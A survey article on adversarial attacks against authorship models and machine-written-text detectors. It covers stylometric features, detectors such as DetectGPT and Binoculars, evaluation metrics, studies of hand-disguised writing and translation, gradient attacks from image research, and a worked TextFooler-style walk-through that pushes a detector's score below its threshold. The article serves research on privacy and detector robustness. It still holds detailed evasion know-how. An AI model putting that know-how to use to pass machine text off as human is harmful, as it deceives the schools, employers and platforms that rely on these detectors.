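# Adversarial attacks on authorship models and machine-text detectors, and how they compare with attacks on audio and video deepfake detectors

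## The models under attack and how success is measured

An authorship model is a program that predicts which person wrote a text, and a machine-text detector is one that predicts whether a language model wrote it. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to give a probability to every possible next word; it generates text by picking each word according to those probabilities. Forensic linguists apply authorship models to anonymous letters, and literary historians to disputed plays. Schools, employers and online platforms run detectors on essays, job applications and posts.

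An adversarial attack on an authorship model or machine-text detector rewrites the text to change the model's judgement while keeping the meaning. A whistleblower might do this to stay anonymous, or a student to hide that an essay was machine-written. The changes an attacker needs to make depend on what the model measures.

### Authorship models

Authorship attribution means choosing the author of a text from a set of candidates. In the textbook version, the true author is always in the set; open-set versions allow the answer "none of them". Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) describes verification as the natural form of the problem when an investigator knows only some of the people who could have written the text.

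Both tasks rest on stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Computational stylometry dates to the early 1960s, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used statistics to settle who wrote twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*. *Sui Generis* (2024), a study of authorship in Latin, recounts that early systems relied on hand-picked features such as word frequency and sentence length.

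Function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "which" are the classic feature. Every text has plenty of them whatever its subject, so their frequencies are easy to estimate. In one experiment that Wang cites, 60 function words were enough to distinguish between two authors in a group of eight 81.5% of the time.

Letter sequences, or character n-grams, are runs of n characters, including spaces and punctuation. The three-character sequences in "the cat" are "the", "he\_", "e\_c", "\_ca" and "cat", where "\_" marks a space. Counting them captures spelling habits, word endings, punctuation and function words. They work well, though it is less clear why. In a comparison of 39 measures on newspaper columnists, they were the best single family of measures. The same comparison found that adding punctuation marks to a list of common words raised accuracy among forty candidates from 45% to 61%.

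Part-of-speech features are more abstract still. A program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the counts of label sequences describe a writer's grammar without the vocabulary. The evidence for these features is mixed. In one study that researchers often cite to support them, grammatical features were outperformed on three of four tasks.

Whatever features it uses, the program turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. It then measures the distance between vectors or passes them to a classifier.

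All of these features also reflect topic to some extent. In a Greek newspaper corpus, four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the subject of the article. The accuracy of a classifier built on three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers swapped the subject domains of the training and test texts. Text length and the number of candidate authors matter as much. In one study, reliable attribution of English novels required at least about 5,000 words. In another, accuracy was about 80% with two candidates and 11% with 145.

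Newer systems learn the features with a neural network that maps each text to a vector. Training pulls the vectors of texts by one author together and pushes those of different authors apart, which *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes as a supervised contrastive objective. The trained network also works on authors who were not in the training data. The best-known example is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which learned from millions of Reddit posts and can merge several texts by one person into a single vector. On a collection of blogs, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that LUAR gave a same-author pair a higher score than a different-author pair 76% of the time from single posts, and 96% of the time from five posts each. A simple comparison of weighted word counts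 scored 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Learned vectors still encode a good deal of information about topic. Wang reports that the corresponding figure for one such model dropped from 79% to 58% when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation, so that subject matter could not separate them. When researchers used a language model to rewrite blog posts heavily, LUAR's attribution accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points. The same treatment of news articles made no significant difference, apparently because each journalist covered a fixed beat and the topic was enough to identify the author. An attack that removes much of an author's style can therefore still fail if the topic identifies the author.

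The two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and tested 50 systems on a held-out tenth of them. For attribution, each system had to find another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates, and the best one placed a correct text in its top five for only 25.8% of queries. For verification, the best system scored a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair 96.8% of the time. These figures are compatible because, if about 3% of wrong candidates outrank the right one, some 700 documents would rank above it in a pool of that size. The pool also mixes ten languages, so many of the wrong pairs must be easy to reject.

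### Machine-text detectors

A machine-text detector gives each text a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether a machine wrote the text. Most detectors either use word probabilities from an existing language model or learn from labelled examples to tell human text from machine text.

Detectors that use word probabilities are called "zero-shot" because they need no training examples of machine text. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a language model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37 after the word "President", "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The log-likelihood detector averages the logarithm of the probability of each word in the text. "Joe" would contribute −0.99 and "Donald" −2.21. Language models write by choosing probable words, so machine text tends to average closer to zero than human text. Many papers report perplexity, which carries the same information but rises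 as the text becomes less probable.

This measure is weak on unusual subjects, because text about them is improbable whoever writes it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They had GPT-4 write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the text's perplexity was well above the average for human writing. A detector given only the text, without the prompt, would classify it as human.

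Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing a text with its own near neighbours. Their method blanks out short spans of the passage, up to about 15% of the words, and has a second model fill the gaps. After about a hundred such rewrites it computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where p is the probability under the language model, x the original passage and x̃ a rewrite. A machine text usually sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less probable and d is large. Changes to a human text go either way and d stays near zero. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage, that is, how sharply it falls away on all sides. On fake news from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, AUROC (the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one)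 rose from 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method to 0.95.

A hundred rewrites per passage is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, kept the passage as it stands and compared each word with the alternatives at that same position. Their score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the model draws each word at random, given the real words before it. In the "President" example, "Joe" is more probable than the average draw and pushes the score up. Machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0. The method ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and was also more accurate.

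Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related language models and divides one quantity by another:

B(x) = log-perplexity of x / log-cross-perplexity of x.

The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under one model. The denominator measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same positions are under the other, which is roughly the perplexity expected of machine-written text in that context. An odd subject raises both, so dividing them cancels most of its effect. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.

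All four methods check for words that are more probable than a human writer's would be. An attacker can therefore try to evade any of them by making the wording less predictable without spoiling it.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of applying a formula. Developers usually start with a pre-trained network such as RoBERTa, which turns text into vectors, and adjust it on human and machine examples until it separates them. OpenAI built its detector for the GPT-2 models this way, using web documents as the human examples and GPT-2 output as the machine ones. The classifier learns whatever happens to distinguish the two sets of examples. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) trained five networks of this type. Each reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts from the source it had trained on, and each did worse on texts from another source. A stylometric classifier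 with about 60 hand-built features did as well as the networks on text from a familiar source. Its most useful features were the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence and the density of stock phrases typical of AI writing.

The RADAR detector (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) is a classifier trained alongside a paraphrasing model. The paraphraser rewrites machine text and earns a reward when the detector scores the result as human. The detector then trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the new paraphrases, and the two models take turns until the detector stops improving. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a detector trains on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them.

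Watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, because the generating software must favour words from a "green" list. A detector then checks whether the text contains too many of those words (*Enhancing the Robustness of AI-Generated Text Detectors*, 2025).

Deepfake detectors for speech and video perform the same kind of classification. A speech detector uses the sound to classify speech as recorded or synthetic. A video detector uses the moving image, sometimes with the soundtrack, to classify footage as genuine or generated by a neural network. Mitchell and colleagues note that many methods for images depend on the continuous nature of image data and are hard to apply directly to text. This difference also affects attackers, who can change a pixel by an invisible amount but cannot do the same to a word.

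### What counts as an attack

Let f be the model and x a text that f judges correctly. An attack is a search for a text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x′) ≥ t,

where sim measures closeness in meaning and t is the least closeness the attacker will accept. Without the second condition the problem is trivial, because the attacker could submit some other text altogether.

Attackers have three different aims:

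- **Evasion** changes an input so that a detector no longer flags it. The verdict on a machine text goes from "machine" to "human".
- **Obfuscation** rewrites a text so that a model no longer recognises its author. Any wrong answer will do.
- **Impersonation** rewrites a text so that a model attributes it to a chosen other author. Only one wrong answer will do.

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) defines obfuscation and impersonation for authorship verification. Obfuscation succeeds when a model that correctly matched two texts by the same author now judges them to be by different authors. In impersonation, the model correctly told two authors' texts apart before the attack, but afterwards judges them to be by the same author. For attribution, impersonation is usually harder because the rewritten text has to resemble one particular author's writing, not just differ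 from the original author's.

Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how each part of the input raises or lowers the score. In a black-box attack, they lack this access. Some black-box attackers can query the target by submitting texts and reading the score or verdict, which is enough to guide a search over word substitutions. Others cannot query the target, so they attack a surrogate model that they control and rely on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against another.

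Attackers have more access to some detectors than to others. Anyone can download the models behind Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR and attack a private copy. OpenAI's 2023 detector was available only through a web page, and the company withdrew it that July. There is some reason to expect that an attack developed on one detector will also work on another, particularly if both are probability-based. Fast-DetectGPT works on ChatGPT output even though it scores the text with a different and much smaller model. Bao and colleagues attribute this to features that language models share because they all learn from vast amounts of human writing. An attacker could probably also use one model as a substitute for another.

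In work on attacks, "white-box" refers to the attacker's access to the detector, but Mitchell et al. and Bao et al. use it for a detector that has access to the language model suspected of writing the text.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. If a detector flags 800 of 1,000 machine texts, then misses 600 of those 800 after they are rewritten, the rate is 75%. The same rewritten texts can give a different rate if the decision threshold is stricter or looser. Alperin and colleagues set theirs at the equal error rate, the point at which the verifier wrongly accepts different-author pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-author pairs.

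AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For authorship verification, it is the probability that a random same-author pair scores above a random different-author pair. But anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and most of the harm comes from false positives, which are human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. In OpenAI's own test on difficult cases, the detector it later withdrew caught 26% of machine texts and flagged 9% of human ones.

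Many papers therefore report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of machine texts caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, split their human documents in half, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores in one half, and checked it on the other. With Binoculars, this threshold flagged 6 of 720 held-out human documents and 531 of 720 machine documents, a detection rate of 74%. At a 1% false positive rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 100 students, which is why Hans and colleagues prefer a limit of 0.01%. The 1% rate also holds only for unedited human text, and some edits push it far higher.

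AUROC and the detection rate can rank detectors quite differently. These are results from Shill and Nandi on unattacked English text from eleven generators:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 21% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (scoring with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 69% |
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 74% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 24% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 23% |

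RADAR has the highest AUROC and catches about a third as many machine texts as Binoculars.

An attack can even move the two measures in opposite directions. Take an invented detector and 100 human texts. Ninety of them score 1, nine score 4 and one scores 8. A threshold of 5 flags exactly one, so the false positive rate is 1%. Now take ten machine texts, before and after an attack that pulls all their scores to the same middling value:

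| | Scores of the ten machine texts | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | six score 9, four score 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| After | all ten score 3 | 0.90 | 0% |

Before the attack, six machine texts score above every human text and four score above none, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, each of the ten scores above 90 of the 100 human texts, so AUROC rises to 0.90. But none of them reaches the threshold, so the attack success rate is 100%. Judged by AUROC alone, the attack would seem to have helped the detector. The two measures disagree because AUROC counts comparisons with all human texts, most of which were never near the threshold, while the detection rate depends only on the few human texts that look most like machine writing.

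The effect is milder in real data. When Shill and Nandi tested Binoculars on text rewritten by the paraphrasing model DIPPER, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

The remaining quantity to measure is how well an attack preserves meaning, since an attack that produces gibberish can still have a high success rate. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that the original and the rewrite share. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model, so synonyms get partial credit. A fourth common measure converts each text into a single vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On all four, a score near 1 means close agreement.

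Word overlap is a poor measure of preserved meaning here, because a good disguise has to change the words. Shill and Nandi found that DIPPER changed the word at 96.1% of positions, yet the cosine similarity to the original was 0.874. Swapping in synonyms changed 20.9% of positions and scored 0.917. Deleting articles such as "the" changed 81.6% of positions, since every later word shifts, but the similarity was still 0.991. Cosine similarity can also stay high when a rewrite drops a "not" and reverses the claim.

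## Disguising writing style by hand and by translation, 2000 to 2012

### Why writers might need a disguise

The internet privacy tools of the 1990s hid where a message came from by passing it through intermediaries and removing the headers that named the sender, but they barely changed the text. Rao and Rohatgi (2000), in *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, showed that the text could be enough to identify the writer.

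Rao and Rohatgi collected five years of posts from sci.crypt, a newsgroup about cryptography, and split each prolific poster's writing into an earlier and a later part, as if two people had written them. A program compared how often each part used common function words, and paired two parts if each was the other's closest match. With at least 10,000 words in each part, it correctly matched the two parts for 34 of 42 posters and made one false match. About 6,500 words worked almost as well. Rao and Rohatgi concluded that anyone who had written a few thousand words under a pseudonym was at risk, but that people who had written only short messages were not yet at risk.

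A spelling checker would remove some of the clues, such as the "naiive" that one regular poster always wrote, or another's "cought" and "propietary". Function words are harder to hide because they appear in every sentence. Rao and Rohatgi suggested translating a message into another language and back, but called the idea "somewhat facetious" because the translation software of the time would have badly distorted the meaning.

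Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, estimated how much editing it would take to disguise an author's style. They were concerned about whistleblowers, who may keep quiet about wrongdoing if they expect an employer or government to identify them. They used the twelve disputed *Federalist* essays, which scholars now credit to James Madison, and imagined that Madison wanted to avoid recognition. A program identified the words that best separated him from the other candidate, Alexander Hamilton, and set a target frequency for each. In essay 49, for example, Madison would have had to use "upon" six times instead of never, and "on" seven times instead of sixteen. About 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to make five classifiers attribute all twelve essays to Hamilton.

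However, Kacmarcik and Gamon altered only the word counts given to the classifiers and never rewrote the essays, so the experiment does not show whether a person could make these changes and still produce natural prose. The disguise was also shallow, as a technique called unmasking showed. Unmasking trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the words it relied on most, and repeats the process. If one person wrote both sets, accuracy falls quickly because only a few superficial habits separate them. When the altered essays were compared with Madison's known work, accuracy still fell quickly, although more slowly than with the original essays. Making 25 changes per 1,000 words slowed the fall further.

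### The 2012 experiment

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, had people write the disguised texts themselves. They describe an employee called Alice who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at a company of about 100 people. Her employer already has everyone's reports and emails to compare with the letter. They also cite a former WikiLeaks spokesman who attended a talk on stylometry and later wrote that stylometry software would have revealed that the same two people were behind all of the organisation's press releases and correspondence.

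The team recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that met its requirements. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and wrote two new pieces of about 500 words:

- In the obfuscation task, they described their neighbourhood, as if for a college application, while trying to hide their style. The instructions gave no advice on how to do this.
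- In the imitation task, they read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then narrated their own day in his style, in the third person.

The participants were not professional writers and had no training in stylometry. The whole job took them about an hour.

The team then used three classifiers to try to identify the authors. One was a small neural network that used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another gave extra weight to words with many synonyms, on the theory that choosing one of them reveals more about the author. The strongest was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates groups of examples. It used 557 features, including function words, letter sequences and parts of speech. The team trained each classifier on earlier writing by 5 to 40 candidates and averaged the results over 1,000 random sets of candidates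 for each set size.

On earlier writing, the support vector machine picked the correct author from 40 candidates about 82% of the time. On the obfuscated essays, it lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance, while the other two classifiers did no better than chance. The paper's summary that obfuscation reduced every method to random guessing is therefore slightly too strong.

Imitation lowered the support vector machine's accuracy even further. When the team added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the most easily fooled classifier attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, and the support vector machine about half as many. But McCarthy was probably an easy target, because a third-person story about getting out of bed is likely to read more like a novel than like a work report.

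Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and both sets of disguised essays did have shorter sentences and simpler words than the same people's earlier work.

Brennan and colleagues tested translation separately, on a smaller collection of texts by 12 people recruited mostly at their own university. Google Translate and Bing Translator converted each passage into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. The synonym-based classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 84.5% on the originals to 84.8% after Google translated them into Japanese and back. The accuracy of the support vector machine, which used only the simple measures in this test, fell from 65% to 46%.

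The translations were often poor as well. McCarthy's line "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", translated through German and Japanese and back into English, began "You are dead, that there always is set". Simple sentences stayed understandable, but their style often changed little.

Brennan and colleagues concluded that disguising style by hand works very well and that machine translation does not. They advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless the writer almost certainly did not change their style on purpose. Aylin Caliskan and Rachel Greenstadt also found translation weak in 2012, when they could still identify authors from translated text with high accuracy, as *Protecting Anonymous Speech* (2021) notes. The main drawback of manual disguise is the effort it takes. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes the process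 as very time-consuming and laborious, and researchers have since built programs to automate it.

### Repeating the experiment with a control group

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) reran the analysis on the original essays and found the same large drops in accuracy. The original design was seriously flawed because nobody had written a new essay without trying to disguise their style, so the researchers then repeated the experiment with new writers.

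Brennan and colleagues measured normal accuracy by cross-validation. They divided the earlier writing into ten parts, trained a classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. But one person's school essays or work reports often cover similar subjects. The team also cut longer documents into 500-word passages, so a classifier could train on one passage of an essay and be tested on another. Shared topics therefore made it easier to identify the author.

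Subject matter did not help identify who wrote the new essays, since someone whose earlier writing was all about accounting now had to describe their neighbourhood. Accuracy would have fallen even if they had written in their usual style, but the 2012 comparison counted the whole fall as an effect of the disguise.

In the replication, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. All of them described their neighbourhood, and each wrote only one essay. The control group received no instructions about style, while the other two groups received the original obfuscation or imitation instructions. The team also put the control essays through Google Translate. These are the support vector machine's results with ten candidates, where chance is 10%:

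| Condition | Writers | Accuracy | Fall from control, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 21 | 36.6% | – |
| Obfuscation | 27 | 14.0% | 22.6 |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 17 | 21.5% | 15.1 |
| Control essays translated through Japanese | 21 | 23.6% | 13.0 |
| Control essays translated through German | 21 | 26.5% | 10.1 |
| Control essays translated through German and Japanese | 21 | 28.9% | 7.7 |

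The control figure shows how misleading the old baseline was. Even with only ten candidates, the classifier identified just 36.6% of writers who were not hiding their style. The same type of classifier had scored 82.1% with forty candidates on the earlier writing of the 2012 participants. The two groups of people differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the change of subject and task accounts for much of the original drop. A score of 14% would be 68 points below the old baseline but is only 22.6 points below the control group.

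Obfuscation still gave useful protection. It removed about three-fifths of the correct identifications, and with twenty candidates it cut accuracy from 30.2% to 4.3%, slightly below chance.

The groups were small, though. The accuracies in the table correspond to identifying about 8 of the 21 controls, 4 of the 27 obfuscators and 4 of the 17 imitators. Two more correct identifications among the imitators would have removed most of the apparent benefit of imitation. Wang and colleagues report that every difference is statistically significant, but their tests appear to treat the results from 1,000 random sets of candidates as separate observations, even though the sets overlap heavily. A control group of 21 people, for example, contains only 21 different sets of 20. The evidence for obfuscation is fairly good, since two experiments found a large effect, but the exact sizes of the obfuscation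 and imitation effects are uncertain.

Imitation was a more effective disguise than obfuscation in 2012, but less effective in the replication. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have differed in skill, or that McCarthy's style may be easier to imitate when narrating a day than when describing a neighbourhood. The original task also told imitators to write in the third person, and Brennan and colleagues thought this probably explained the extra personal pronouns in the imitation essays. Part of the apparent effect of imitation could therefore have come from that instruction.

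The replication also began years before it was published. Participants wrote their essays between March and June 2019, and the 2022 preprint of *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* gives November 2021 as the date of its first version. Besides the support vector machine, Wang and colleagues tested a function-word classifier and a version of RoBERTa, but none of the large language models that can now identify authors.

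### A second look at translation

Translation disguised style better in the replication than in the 2012 study. Translating the essays into Japanese and back lowered accuracy almost as much as imitation did, and it took the writer no effort. This test compared the same 21 essays before and after translation, so differences between groups of writers cannot explain the result, as they could in the manual tests.

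Google had replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one in 2016, and the new translations usually kept the meaning. Better software is only part of the reason the two teams reached different conclusions. In 2012, a round trip through Japanese had already cut the support vector machine's accuracy by 19 points. Brennan and colleagues dismissed the method largely because the remaining accuracy, close to 50%, was too high for anyone who needed to stay anonymous. Wang and colleagues' classifier was much less accurate to begin with, so a smaller fall left it naming the right person less than a quarter of the time.

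Translation still left some short sentences and spelling mistakes unchanged. One writer's "optomistic" remained after translation through German, which is the kind of clue that Rao and Rohatgi had found on sci.crypt. Another writer's "footbal" became "foot bales". Online translation is also risky because an employer or government that monitors internet traffic might see a whistleblower using the service. Wang and colleagues therefore say that any translation tool for this purpose must work offline.

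In this section, translation is used only to hide which person wrote a text. Using translation to hide that a machine wrote a text is a separate problem, with different detectors and results.

### The privacy case today

Alice's employer had to collect thousands of words from each suspect, but a large language model may already have been trained on the suspects' writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word extracts from her writing, and that the model named her every time. It could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

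*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested authorship identification on a much larger scale. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Its accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing had been in its training data. Iyyer describes the available defences as limited. The 2012 and 2019 essays do not show whether manual disguise would work against such a model, because both teams tested only much weaker classifiers.

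Changing a text's style also leaves in place facts that can identify its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. It used details such as career history, interests and location, which would remain in any rewrite that preserved the meaning. However, these users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum, and Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be much harder to identify.

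## Adversarial examples move from images to words, 2013 to 2020

Attacks on text classifiers grew out of research on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made neural networks misclassify photographs by changing the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. They called the altered photographs "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a leading image classifier labelled a series of them "ostrich".

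The changes were small but not random. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still identified about half correctly. It identified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although these were much easier to read.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. Many of the resulting pictures also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or had been trained on a separate set of images, which was early evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models.

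### Following the gradient

Most later attacks set a limit on the change first and then look for the most damaging change within it. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label y less probability. The attacker tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Other attacks limit the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This limit allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

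Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an invisible change of this kind switched a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

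Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 150,000 values and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers the others by the same amount, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

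The one-step method was built for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and it does not find the smallest change that works. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. At small values of ε, repeated steps fooled the classifier more often than a single step did. Many of the altered images still fooled it after the team printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone.

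Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterated attack under the name projected gradient descent. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached a similar loss almost every time, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Networks they trained on the attacked images still classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attack tested, but only 46% of small colour photographs. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still describes projected gradient descent as a widely accepted strong attack. Researchers have also used gradient attacks of this kind on deepfake detectors.

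### Why the formula fails on text

Several of the assumptions behind these attacks don't hold for text. A classifier turns each word into a vector, so an attacker with access to the model can compute a gradient for that vector and take a small step. But the step almost never ends at another word's vector. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "big" at (2.0, 1.0) and "large" at (2.4, 1.2). A small step from "big" might lead to (2.1, 1.1), where the nearest word is still "big", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. A much larger step would reach another word, but not necessarily one that fits the sentence.

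Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, describe a 2016 method that moved a word's vector and then picked the closest real word. According to Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, that method ignored meaning and grammar and produced incoherent text.

Alzantot and colleagues also point out that readers can see every change to a text. An image attack spreads its effect over thousands of invisible changes, but an attack on a 200-word text can replace at most 200 words. Replacing all of them with near neighbours would produce nonsense, so an attacker has to find a few replacements that each have a large effect.

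Replacing even one word can change a sentence's meaning enough that its correct label changes too. For example, a classifier should switch from positive to negative when "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie".

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients without producing points between words. Their attack is white-box and mainly targets classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position for that character and a 0 everywhere else. Changing the character a to b means replacing one 1 with a 0 and one 0 with a 1. The estimated rise in the loss is therefore

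∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters. If the gradient is −0.2 at the current letter and 0.5 at a possible replacement, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one. But a single gradient computation ranks every possible swap at every position, and each of them produces a real string of characters.

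HotFlip combines several swaps using a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step and extends them. With ten partial solutions, five swaps, a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, testing every option directly would take about 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 runs of the classifier. HotFlip needs about 50 runs and the same number of gradient computations.

In one news story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. The attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. But a spelling checker could undo many of them.

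HotFlip did much worse when it replaced whole words. To preserve meaning, the team required each new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the original, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two replacements changed the classifier's prediction for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Greedy word substitution

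HotFlip needs the target's gradients, which the operator of an online classifier usually does not provide. Alzantot and colleagues used only the scores the target returned. Their program made many altered copies of a text, combined the ones that moved the scores furthest toward a wrong answer, and altered them again, imitating natural selection. It fooled a film-review classifier 97% of the time while changing about 15% of the words, but it needed thousands of queries per text.

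A greedy algorithm is cheaper because it makes the best available change at each step and never goes back. The standard version is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It works in two stages:

1. Delete each word in turn, record how far the target's score falls, and rank the words by that fall. Leave out function words such as "the".
2. Starting with the most influential word, collect possible synonyms. Discard any that are a different part of speech or make the sentence too different in meaning, and submit the rest to the target. If any of them changes the verdict, use the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

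Jin and colleagues tested this procedure on classifiers of sentiment, news topics and fake news, and on models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. It also works on a machine-text detector that returns a score, and researchers later applied it to the scripts of synthetic speech.

Take an invented detector that flags any text with a score above 0.5, and the sentence "The results clearly demonstrate significant improvements", which scores 0.91. The first stage gives these results:

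| Deleted word | Score without it | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| results | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| clearly | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| demonstrate | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| significant | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| improvements | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The program starts with "demonstrate", which has the largest effect, and then moves on to "clearly":

| Word to replace | Candidate | Result of the checks | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
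| demonstrate | demonstration | rejected: noun | – |
| demonstrate | protest | rejected: different meaning | – |
| demonstrate | prove | accepted | 0.72 |
| demonstrate | show | accepted | 0.66 |
| clearly | clear | rejected: adjective | – |
| clearly | plainly | accepted | 0.43 |
| clearly | obviously | accepted | 0.48 |

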